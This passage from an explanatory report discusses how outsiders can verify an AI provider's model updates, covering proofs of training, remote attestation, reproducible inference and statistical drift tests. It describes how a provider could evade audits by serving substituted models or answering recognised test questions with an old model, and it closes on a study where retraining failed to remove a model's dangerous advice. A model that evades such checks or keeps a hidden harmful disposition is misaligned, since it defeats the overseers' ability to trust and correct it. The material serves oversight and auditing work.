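| 7 billion weights, 512 tokens | 76 seconds | 18 seconds | 9,000 times |
| 7 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 40 seconds | 11,100 times |
| 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | 327 seconds | 47 seconds | not measured |

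(A token is a word or part of a word.) The proving times are fairly close to the developers' figures, so most of the difference probably comes from how long each group assumed the plain step takes.

Going by the figures for 2,048 tokens, the smaller model could run 1,000 steps in about 23 seconds. Proving those steps would take about 70 hours, and checking the proofs would take about 11 hours. An auditor who is allowed to see the weights and data would therefore save a lot of time by replaying every step instead. The proofs are worth the extra time only if the company has to keep its weights and data secret from her. Other designs are quicker to check. Xia and colleagues list one that reportedly takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove a step and less than a fifth of a second to check it, but they give no model size.

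Memory is also a limit. The larger model in the table needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has, but it fitted on an 80-gigabyte one. A proof has to account for every intermediate result as well as the weights. The cryptography also uses whole numbers that are often about 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

Most of these systems first convert the model's decimal numbers to a whole-number format, so the proof is about a slightly different calculation from the one the chips normally run. If the company proves the converted training but gives patients the weights from the ordinary training, the two sets of weights have different hashes, and version 2 is not exactly the model in the proof. The company would have to use the converted model or find another way to connect it to the ordinary one.

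A company could shorten the proving time by committing to every step and proving only a random sample. The formula for replay then gives the chance of catching an edit. Proving 1% of the 1,000 steps would take about 42 minutes instead of 70 hours, but an edit in a single step would have a 99% chance of going undetected. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) skips the individual steps and proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score, which doesn't show how the company trained it.

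### The case for verifying frontier training

The largest models are far too large for these systems to handle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which proposed replaying stretches of declared training, put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the computation used in training. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that this figure reflects how researchers have built the proofs so far, and that a different design could reduce the overhead to a few per cent.

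The training in question is *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but regulators depend on the company's own count. An international agreement would face the same problem with more at stake. Building special verification chips instead would take an estimated six to ten years, and states would have to trust the few firms able to make them.

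Their design works as follows:

1. Before training, the company publishes commitments to the model's design, its starting weights and its data.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The company runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the committed design.
3. During training, the company's chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model, at every step. Devices belonging to the auditor hash the traffic between the company's machines.
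4. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results. The company runs the calculation again and proves that those entries are correct and match both the earlier hashes and the recorded traffic.

Most of the saving comes from step 4, in which the company reruns the calculation on ordinary chips and the proof covers only the randomly chosen entries. If 1% of the entries in a table are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss them all is 0.99^4605, or about 1 in 10²⁰. The proof also follows the chips' own rounding rules, which avoids the conversion to whole numbers.

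A company that produces all the evidence itself could commit to a consistent set of numbers for a training run that never happened. The recorded traffic addresses this weakness by providing an outside record.

For a model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million, Peigné and colleagues estimate a total overhead of $2 million to $10 million. Most of that pays for making the chips' results exactly repeatable. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost about $14,000, so their plan includes only ten such proofs in 100,000 steps. Another 10,600 or so cheaper challenges would each test a single operation or a few layers. All the challenges together would cost about $326,000.

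This plan suits a regulator who wants to know how much computing went into a model. A company that secretly trains on twice the declared data has to use undeclared examples in about half its steps, and seven random checks of the inputs would catch it with 99% probability. The plan is much less likely to catch an edit made in a single step. A particular step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among the ten with a complete proof, and most of the less demanding challenges would test only one operation in the step they reach.

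The biggest uncertainty is whether the proofs will work at all. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of *backpropagation*, the calculation of gradients, for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. Peigné and colleagues call this the riskiest of their thirteen open problems and set a first target of only a million weights. If these proofs can't be made to work, they would have to redesign the method. Their estimate of about 36 months to a working prototype, counted from June 2026, depends on solving this problem and several of the others.

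The measurements behind the cost estimate are also limited. Making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on one machine with eight processors. Some common ways of dividing a larger model among processors would slow training further until somebody writes new software for them. The auditor's devices can't capture traffic inside a machine, and nobody has settled how to match the traffic they do capture with the numbers in the model. Chips also make occasional undetected errors, perhaps hundreds in a run of this size, and a dishonest company could try to pass off a deliberate change as one of them.

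The design doesn't yet cover models that send each word to a few specialised parts of the network, training spread over several data centres, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. Many leading models use at least one of these, so "frontier" overstates the design's scope. Peigné and colleagues say the design could be extended to cover all three without being replaced, but none of these extensions exists yet.

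The design also wouldn't cover the company's retraining in the example, because that starts from a finished model. If the company used low-rank fine-tuning, it could prove the steps with existing systems, but this would be very expensive. Sealing the records and letting an auditor replay the training under a confidentiality agreement would cost far less. If the retraining was short, the auditor could replay all of it.

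## Checking that the recorded model is the one in use

Even if the auditor has replayed the whole retraining and confirmed that it produced the file the company calls version 2, the company could be running a different model. The hospital's patients never receive the file. They send questions over the internet to a server, where the company decides what runs.

The company could save money by running something other than the recorded model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to do this. A provider can switch to a smaller model when its servers are busy, compress the weights more than it advertises, skip some of the model's layers, drop the earlier part of a long conversation, or reuse a stored answer to a similar question. If it does this only occasionally, users can't tell from the text. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney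 and Wood, 2025) notes that providers could use a public commitment to a model to prove that they are serving it, even to users who reach it only over the internet.

### The Llama 4 ranking

In April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick. A version of it placed high on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The ranked version, labeled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", wasn't the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena called the ranked version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

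LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the customised version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* is milder than its title. It points out that the ranking's rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled this one as experimental. But nothing told readers that the results didn't apply to the model they could download.

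With a hash beside the score, anyone could have hashed the downloaded files and seen that they didn't match. Outsiders can't do this when a company keeps its weights secret. Even LMArena receives only answers, so it would have to take the company's word for the hash. Three methods can connect answers to a recorded hash, but unlike outside tests of the system's behaviour, they all need the operator's cooperation.

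### Remote attestation

In *remote attestation*, a chip signs a statement about which software a machine has loaded. The chip maker gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. A typical check then works as follows:

1. As the server starts, it hashes each program before running it, and the chip records the hashes. These hashes are the *measurements*.
2. The server creates a pair of keys for receiving encrypted questions and keeps the private one in protected hardware.
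3. The chip signs the measurements together with the public key.
4. The user's device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurements with a list of acceptable software.
5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the question with the server's public key.

The signed statement has to include the public key, as Mortensen (2025) explains in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*. Without the key, the company could present an honest server's attestation and have the patient encrypt the question for a different server.

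Apple uses this method on the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only log with measurements of all code that runs on these servers. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so that researchers can inspect it. Before sending a request, the phone receives a list of available servers and encrypts the request only for those whose measurements match a release in the log. An iPhone would therefore send nothing to a server running unlogged software, just as browsers reject unlogged certificates.

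In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel and NVIDIA processors alongside a Google security chip. Apple still has to approve all the software. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen key isn't enough to forge it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who work at Google, write that the platform meets Apple's security and transparency goals, but Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, which started with an outside auditor's review of the design and a promise of more attestation later.

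Apple designed its system mainly to keep users' data private. The hospital also wants to know whether the weights are those of version 2, so the attestation has to cover them. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the attested software contains the expected hashes of the weight files and loads the model only if the files match. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's cloud service Azure publishes rules that name the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

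If the hospital's list of acceptable software still includes version 1, the company can quietly go back to version 1 and every check will pass. The hospital would have to remove old versions from the list with each release.

### Trusting the chip maker

Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on chips of this kind. This is a serious weakness for the hospital, because it doubts the operator, and the operator may have the machines in its own building. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers arrive at a data centre. An operator that wanted to cheat would skip such precautions, so outsiders need evidence that someone independent carried them out.

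The hospital also has to trust the chip maker. Anyone with the maker's root key can certify a chip that doesn't exist and sign any measurements in its name. Song adds that attestation works only on particular processors and depends on the maker's firmware and on the chip not leaking its secrets. With Apple's own chips, the operator and the chip maker are the same company. Mortensen imagines a maker that sets every private key to the same trivial value, which would make the attestations worthless.

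A hospital can reasonably assume that Intel or NVIDIA won't help an AI company lie about an update. A state checking on a rival has less reason to assume this if the rival's government could pressure the chip maker. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, discusses a chip with one model's weights built into the metal. Such a chip couldn't run any other model, but the paper considers it unlikely to meet the industry's needs because companies release new models so often.

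### Why the same model gives different numbers

An auditor who is allowed to see the weights can check answers without relying on attestation. The company records each question and answer, along with the random numbers it used to choose the words. The auditor picks some of these records, runs version 2 on the same questions and compares the results. This works only if version 2 gives the same result every time, which it often doesn't.

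As in training, rounding can make the same model produce different results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, and the order depends on the chip, the software and the *batch size* (how many requests the server processes together). The same question may therefore produce slightly different numbers at different times of day. When two words are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. A dishonest company could blame rounding for any mismatch with the recorded model's answers.

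One remedy is to use the same order of addition for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, did this in September 2025 and got identical output in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this reduced speed by about 61.5% and that later software cut the loss to about 34%. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, gives a loss of only about 20% for the Thinking Machines work, so the loss of speed is uncertain. The slowdown can also affect other customers. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of eleven requests running together needed reproducible output, but the whole server slowed down by 56%.

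*BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of each batch fixed instead. Repeated runs on each of three kinds of hardware agreed completely at batch sizes from 1 to 16. Agreement fell to 21.8% at a batch size of 8 with an ordinary method and one model split between two processors.

### Recording the conditions instead

Cankaya leaves the server's software as it is and has the company record whatever determines the rounding. In his experiments, results matched to the last bit when five things stayed the same:

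- the model of chip;
- the weights, in the format the company uses;
- the way the company divides the model among chips;
- the software versions;
- the batch size at each pass through the model.

Only the batch size keeps changing, so the company has to record one extra whole number per pass. The text from other users in the batch made no difference, except in a few programs for compressed weights, where the chip adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

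The auditor doesn't need the same chips as the company either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates their rounding on ordinary processors. For one part of a 4-billion-weight model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values he compared. Once the company has declared its chips, software and batch sizes, it can't blame a mismatch on rounding, so a mismatch means that something in the record is wrong. So far the program covers only NVIDIA chips and doesn't handle models that send each word to a few specialised parts of the network, as most leading models do.

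The chance of catching false records follows the same formula as for training steps. If 0.1% of the answers came from the wrong model, checking 3,200 answers would have about a 96% chance of exposing this. Cankaya estimates that checking this many answers a day would take about three server processors, or at least thirty if they have to imitate the chips' rounding.

That calculation treats the 3,200 answers as independent, but they come from only 50 batches of 64. All requests in a batch run through the same weights, so a company that used the wrong model would probably use it for whole batches. If one batch in a thousand used the wrong model, the auditor would have only about a 5% chance of finding one by checking 50 batches. She would do better to take one answer from each of 3,200 batches. She could do this without seeing the other users' questions, because only their number and length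 affect the rounding.

She would still see the company's weights, and also some patients' questions, which the hospital may not allow. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the checks run inside attested hardware at the provider. This keeps the weights secret, but the hospital has to trust the chip maker again.

The company could also record version 2's answers while sending patients version 1's. To prevent this, the patient's device has to keep a signed receipt with a hash of the answer it received. The auditor can then compare that hash with the record.

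### Proofs of single answers

With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital could check an answer without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. The company commits to the weights of version 2 once. It then attaches a proof to an answer, showing that those weights produced it from the patient's question. Xia and colleagues collected the costs that developers had reported for such proofs:

| System | Model | Proving time per token |
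|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 0.39 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 0.68 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and a Gemma 3 model with 270 million weights | 0.34 to 0.94 seconds |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 seconds |
| Attestable (vendor's figure) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 0.019 seconds |

The developers used different hardware and security settings, and GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the table gives only a rough comparison. The zkLLM figure is easy to misread because it comes from a proof that took about 13 minutes and covered one pass over a text of 2,048 tokens. A model needs a new pass for each word it writes, so proving the passes separately would take minutes per word. DeepProve and zkAgent avoid this by proving a whole answer at once.

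Xia and colleagues tested two of the systems themselves. DeepProve reached 89% of its reported speed in a comparable test. For zkLLM, they measured one layer of a 7-billion-weight model and estimated that the whole model would take about 25 minutes. That is nearly twice the time zkLLM's developers had reported for a larger model, though the setups differed.

The Attestable figure comes from the company's own blog, and Xia and colleagues did not test the system. The reported speed per token is about 16 times that of the next best entry, with a far larger model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable calls these results alpha, meaning an early test version, and that they come from a single sequence of 16,000 tokens. If the company can match this speed in everyday service, proving time will no longer be the main obstacle.

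A second obstacle is that these systems generally prove calculations by a version of the model converted to whole numbers, as in proofs of training. Song's design avoids this conversion. The company's servers run as usual and save some intermediate results, and the company later proves a random sample of the calculations, allowing for normal rounding. The system raised no false alarms in about 3.8 million checks on honest calculations. Proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion weights took seven and a half minutes. Song has not yet proved that this version of the system hides everything it should.

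Because the check relies on sampling, at the default settings the company can skip almost half of the calculation, or replace almost half of the words, and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that save money by switching to a cheaper model for a whole response. They would do little to protect a patient if the company changed only the sentence with the warning. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive, and one altered sentence could still fall below the limit.

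*IMMACULATE* (2026) samples whole answers for the company to prove. With each answer, the user gets a commitment to the numbers behind the model's choice of words, so the company can't change them after it learns which answers were sampled. The company needs to store only about a kilobyte per token.

Even a complete proof shows only that the answer came from the committed weights. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider commits to weights that look like a large model but behave like a much smaller one, and the proofs remain valid. The attack wouldn't work for version 2 if the auditor had replayed its training, because she would know where the weights came from.

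*From Models to Services* (November 2026) still listed verifying a closed model's identity at production scale as an open problem. Attestation is the method closest to everyday use because millions of devices can check it for every request. Re-running gives the auditor evidence that doesn't depend on the chip maker, if the company and the hospital let her see the data.

### A proposal that combines the methods

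A proposal from August 2026 combines all three methods to make *safety cases* checkable. A safety case is a company's argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. Besides the gap between the tested model and the served one, the proposal addresses incomplete test transcripts, which outsiders currently have no way to rule out. It has three parts:

1. Each version in service has a hash in its name, and the company runs it in a way that lets others reproduce its answers.
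2. The company runs its safety tests inside attested hardware, which records the complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. The company places an identical copy of the model in *escrow*, which means that somebody holds it until agreed conditions are met. One possible condition is that public models have already overtaken it on every risk the company tracks. The copy then becomes public, and anyone can check its hash and re-run the transcripts.

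Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the hidden model produced particular answers.

Suppose the company in the example updates its assistant every Monday. Hashing is quick, so the company could easily put a new hash in the name each time, and the hospital would notice every update because the name would change. The hash has to cover the whole manifest, not just the weights. The name is only text from the company's server until attestation, re-running or a proof confirms it.

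The safety tests are harder to fit into a week. If the full set takes ten days, the company will have replaced each version before its results are ready. It could run a short set every week and the full set every three months, but on most days patients would be using a version that had passed only the short set. The hashes would at least let the hospital see which version the full results belong to.

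Automated tests could keep up with model updates. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an attested machine that runs a benchmark on secret weights and issues a certificate linking the score to a hash of those weights. The server that answers patients then attests the same hash. The company could still repeat a test until it liked the score, unless it had to log every attempt.

Escrow works worst when the model is updated weekly. If public models take two years to catch up, the hospital will learn whether the March transcripts were genuine only after about a hundred more updates. Storing the copies is manageable, since 52 uncompressed copies a year of a model with 405 billion weights come to about 42,000 gigabytes, which fits on a few hard disks.

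The company would also resist revealing old versions. One week's weights may differ very little from the next, so publishing the March version while a close descendant was in service would reveal much of the current model. The company would want to wait until it had retired the whole series, which might never happen if it keeps updating the model. An inspector with confidential access to the escrowed copies could re-run the transcripts within days, but the hospital would then be relying on the inspector's word instead of the company's.

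## Detecting a change from outside by its behaviour

The hospital can also test the assistant without the company's help, by asking the same questions before and after 1 March and comparing the answers. This requires only the access that any customer has, and it can expose changes that the company never announced. But a difference in the answers shows only that something changed, not what. If there is no difference, the test may have missed the change.

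### Comparing two samples

An assistant's answers vary even when the system stays the same, so the hospital has to collect many of them. It can then use a *two-sample test*, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. The set it collects first is the *reference sample*.

Suppose the hospital asks about a dangerous pair of medicines ten times in February, and nine of the answers contain a warning. In April it asks ten more times and gets three warnings. A *permutation test* shows how easily chance could produce such a fall:

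1. Put all 20 answers, 12 of them with warnings, into one pile.
2. Split the pile at random into two groups of ten and count the warnings in each.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Work out how often the two counts differ by at least six, as the real ones did.

If the assistant hasn't changed, the dates make no difference, and random splits of the answers should often produce a gap this large. Only 2% of all possible splits do, so the hospital has fair evidence of a change. With four warnings in April instead of three, the figure would be 5.7%, just above the usual limit of 5%.

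That limit sets the *false-alarm rate*, the chance that the test indicates a change when there was none. The test's *power* is the chance that it detects a change of a given size. A stricter limit reduces both. Collecting more answers raises the power, but detecting a small change requires many answers. In the earlier example of functional identity, the share of conversations with a warning fell from 90% to 86%. The hospital would need about 1,000 answers in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop.

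### False alarms in repeated testing

Suppose the hospital runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week for a year, and the company changes nothing in that time. Each test has a 95% chance of raising no false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance that none of the 52 raises one is 0.95⁵², or about 7%, so the hospital has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. A limit of about 0.1% a week keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year to about 5%. But the fall from nine warnings to three would no longer count as a change. With ten answers in each sample and nine warnings in February, the hospital would get an alarm only if none of the new answers contained a warning. To detect a smaller fall, it would need much larger samples.

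According to *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), many companies that monitor AI products repeat a test with a 5% false-alarm rate each time a new result comes in, without correcting for the repetition. On data in which nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of Li's runs.

Another kind of test works like a series of bets and lets the hospital look as often as it likes. The hospital starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the assistant now gives fewer warnings than before. It multiplies its money by 2.8 after each answer without a warning and by 0.8 after each answer with one. If the assistant still warns in 90% of conversations, the average multiplier is

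0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1

so the hospital can't expect to gain. A theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars to one in 20. The hospital can check its balance after every answer and raise the alarm at 20 dollars, and its false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% for as long as it continues. If the first three answers all lack a warning, the balance is already about 22 dollars. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies this kind of test to changes in a model's behaviour.

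The hospital's staff will probably not read thousands of answers. If they have another AI model decide which answers contain a warning, an update to that model can look like a change in the assistant. Li suggests keeping a fixed set of old answers that people have already marked, and regularly having the scoring model mark some of them again. The old answers can't change, so if their marks do, the scoring model must have changed. When Li switched the scoring model from one version of Google's Gemini to another, this method correctly identified the scoring model as the source of the change in all 60 runs.

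### Early studies

The best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy in identifying whether a number was prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, disputed that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, as the study seemed to show. The first version of the study had tested the model's mathematics using only prime numbers. According to the reply, GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" (not prime) in June, so only its default guess had changed, not its ability.

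The figures above come from a later version of the study, in which half of the 1,000 numbers were composite. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. This could explain GPT-4's score in June, but not its 84% in March. The prompt had asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version wrote out and the June version skipped. Without that request, the March version scored 60% and the June version 51%. Most of the drop therefore came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to one instruction.

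The results for programming are even easier to misread. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version put formatting marks around its code, and once Chen and colleagues removed the surrounding text, 70% of its programs passed. Someone who saw only the first two figures would conclude that GPT-4 had become much worse at programming, when it had become better on these 50 problems.

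In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test that doesn't require known correct answers. They had models continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and compared the continuations position by position. If two samples come from the same system, continuations should match about as closely between the samples as within each one. The test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden statistical pattern in their text.

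They then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights, and each check cost less than a dollar. The hospital has no published weights to compare with, but it can use an earlier sample from the same service as its reference.

### Tracking one service over time

For continuous tracking, each check has to be very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but their averages are stable enough to reveal a single step of further training.

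The researchers checked 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) every hour, some for months. To avoid frequent false alarms, they reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The standard deviation measures normal variation, so this is a very strict limit. They still found 37 suspected changes.

The researchers asked providers about some of these changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. The researchers have good evidence of when the answers changed but don't know why. Their method can't distinguish a new model from new chips or software.

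In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes using only the text of a model's answers. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, also returned word probabilities. They set the randomness as low as it goes, so that a model nearly always starts its answer to a given question with the same word. They then look for exceptions, called *border inputs*, where two or more first words are tied for most likely and the model's choice varies. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model always starts with the same one of those words.

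Suppose two first words are equally likely and the hospital asks three times. An unchanged assistant gives the same word all three times in a quarter of cases, so one border input isn't enough. With five independent border inputs, the chance of this happening for all five is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. The researchers used five inputs with three answers each, followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes.

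The researchers could confirm the cause of only one change, using the public change log of the provider Together AI. On 29 January, the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint. In a separate search, however, the researchers found no border inputs for about a fifth of 131 endpoints.

### Honest providers that fail the test

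Such sensitive tests also react to harmless differences. A provider may change the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words, while running exactly the model it advertises. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to tolerate such changes and still catch a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model and does the following:

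1. She collects about 200 answers and computes how improbable each one is under the advertised model, compared with that model's typical answers.
2. She finds the temperature at which the whole batch looks most typical. The provider's setting affects all the answers, so this removes most of its influence.
3. She counts the answers that still look very improbable. If there are more than honest settings would normally produce, she raises the alarm. In one of the test set-ups, the limit was seven out of 200.

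The researchers collected 143,955 answers, many of them from 26 endpoints that they classed as honest. The false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% for any of these. They then made up batches in which another model had written about 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases. The results for one advertised model, Qwen3.8-27B, were as follows:

| Model that wrote 10% of the answers | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
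|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

All three cases with power below 69% involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. For the long answers from its developer's platform, the power never exceeded 7%, even when Qwen3.6-27B produced a quarter of the answers. This is a problem for the hospital, because version 1 is the previous release of version 2 and the company already has it.

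The false-alarm figures also depend on whether the 26 endpoints were running what their providers claimed. The researchers couldn't be certain of this, because they relied on the providers' descriptions and a short test of whether each endpoint applied the temperature setting.

They left out an endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt. The test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, try to avoid this problem by comparing which tools models choose instead of the text they write. They give a model a task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email. Training leaves each model with its own preferences among the tools, and a system prompt rarely changes them.

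The AgentProv audit uses 20 tasks, repeats each one 50 times, and compares the choices with a permutation test. It distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised no false alarms when the researchers compared each model with itself. They then ran five models with three different system prompts each. AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in one of the 15 cases, while an older test by Gao and colleagues did so in 10. For three of the five models, a system prompt of a single space was enough to cause a false alarm in the older test.

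Fifteen cases are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but providers often alter what a model receives. In a scan of 75 endpoints, 44% reported token counts that didn't match the model's official format, and some of those endpoints were adding hidden system prompts.

AgentProv can miss partial substitution. When Wang and colleagues sent half of the requests to GPT-4o and half to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, AgentProv accepted the mixture as GPT-4o. It would therefore be poorly suited to detecting a provider that replaces only 10% of its answers.

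Whether an alarm about a system prompt is false also depends on what the tester wants to know. Wang and colleagues want to know which model is running, so they count such an alarm as false. But the system prompt is part of the system's state, and the edit that made Grok talk about South Africa in May 2025 changed only the prompt. A hospital that wants to know about every change should prefer a test that reacts to prompts, while AgentProv is the better choice for a customer about to accuse a provider of swapping models. Even then, Wang and colleagues point out that a positive result isn't proof.

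### Telling a retraining from a filter

The hospital can sometimes narrow down the cause by choosing its questions carefully. Gao and colleagues trained a model further on programming examples and found that their test could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. Retraining evidently affects answers on subjects unrelated to the new examples, whereas a filter that catches questions about medicines doesn't affect answers on other subjects.

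In the example, the company may have installed such a filter but announced a retraining. The hospital could compare answers about unrelated subjects from before and after 1 March. If only the answers about medicines have changed, a filter becomes more likely and a retraining less likely.

This evidence would be far from conclusive. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added numbers, changes the model much less than ordinary retraining, and Chauvin and colleagues report that every method in their 2025 comparison had difficulty detecting it. A change in the unrelated answers wouldn't confirm the retraining either, because the company may have compressed the weights or moved to new chips in the same week.

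### Changes that tests miss

A company that recognises the test questions can answer them with the old model and everything else with the new one. A test question that is just "x", sent every hour, is easy to recognise. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 tasks, and it passed their test on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones. The hospital should therefore keep its questions secret, make them look like ordinary ones from patients, and replace them regularly.

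Even without deliberate evasion, a test covers only the questions in it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method of Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers of well-known models and warned against treating a pass as proof that a reseller runs the model it claims to run.

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three faults in how the company ran the models. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8%, went to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of those who used the programming tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.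 The other two faults, both from late August, affected how the servers chose words, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Anthropic had not intended any of this, and its own tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The early complaints looked like normal variation in user reports. A log of manifests would not have helped much, because the company could have accurately recorded the routine change on 29 August without knowing that it was making a fault worse.

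An outside test might also have missed the fault in its early weeks. If 0.8% of requests are affected, a random sample of 200 has a 20% chance of containing none of them, and one or two slightly worse answers would be hard to notice. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous message, so the hospital would learn more from 200 separate conversations than from a few long ones.

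In spring 2026 users noticed another decline, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt asked for shorter answers. At first, Anthropic again failed to reproduce the problems in its tests. The API, through which other companies' programs use the same models, was unaffected, so an outsider who tested Claude only through the API would have missed the decline. The hospital should therefore send its test questions through the same app that its patients use.

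## Whether a changed model behaves as claimed

Suppose the hospital has good evidence for most of the announcement. Witnesses have signed the log, an auditor has replayed the retraining, and attestation shows that version 2 is answering patients. All of this concerns the system's state. The patients care about a *disposition*, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as giving dangerous advice to anyone who asks about two particular medicines. It is tempting to infer from the state that this tendency has gone:

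1. The weights have changed.
2. The change came from training the model not to give dangerous advice.
3. Therefore, the model no longer gives dangerous advice.

An auditor can confirm the first two statements by comparing hashes and replaying the training, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Training adjusts the model's answers to particular examples, and nobody can tell from those examples how it will answer every other question.

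### Training that works only on familiar questions

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write programs with security holes. Earlier research had found that such training can also lead a model to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. They then tried to repair the model by training it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. To test the result, they asked it eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each.

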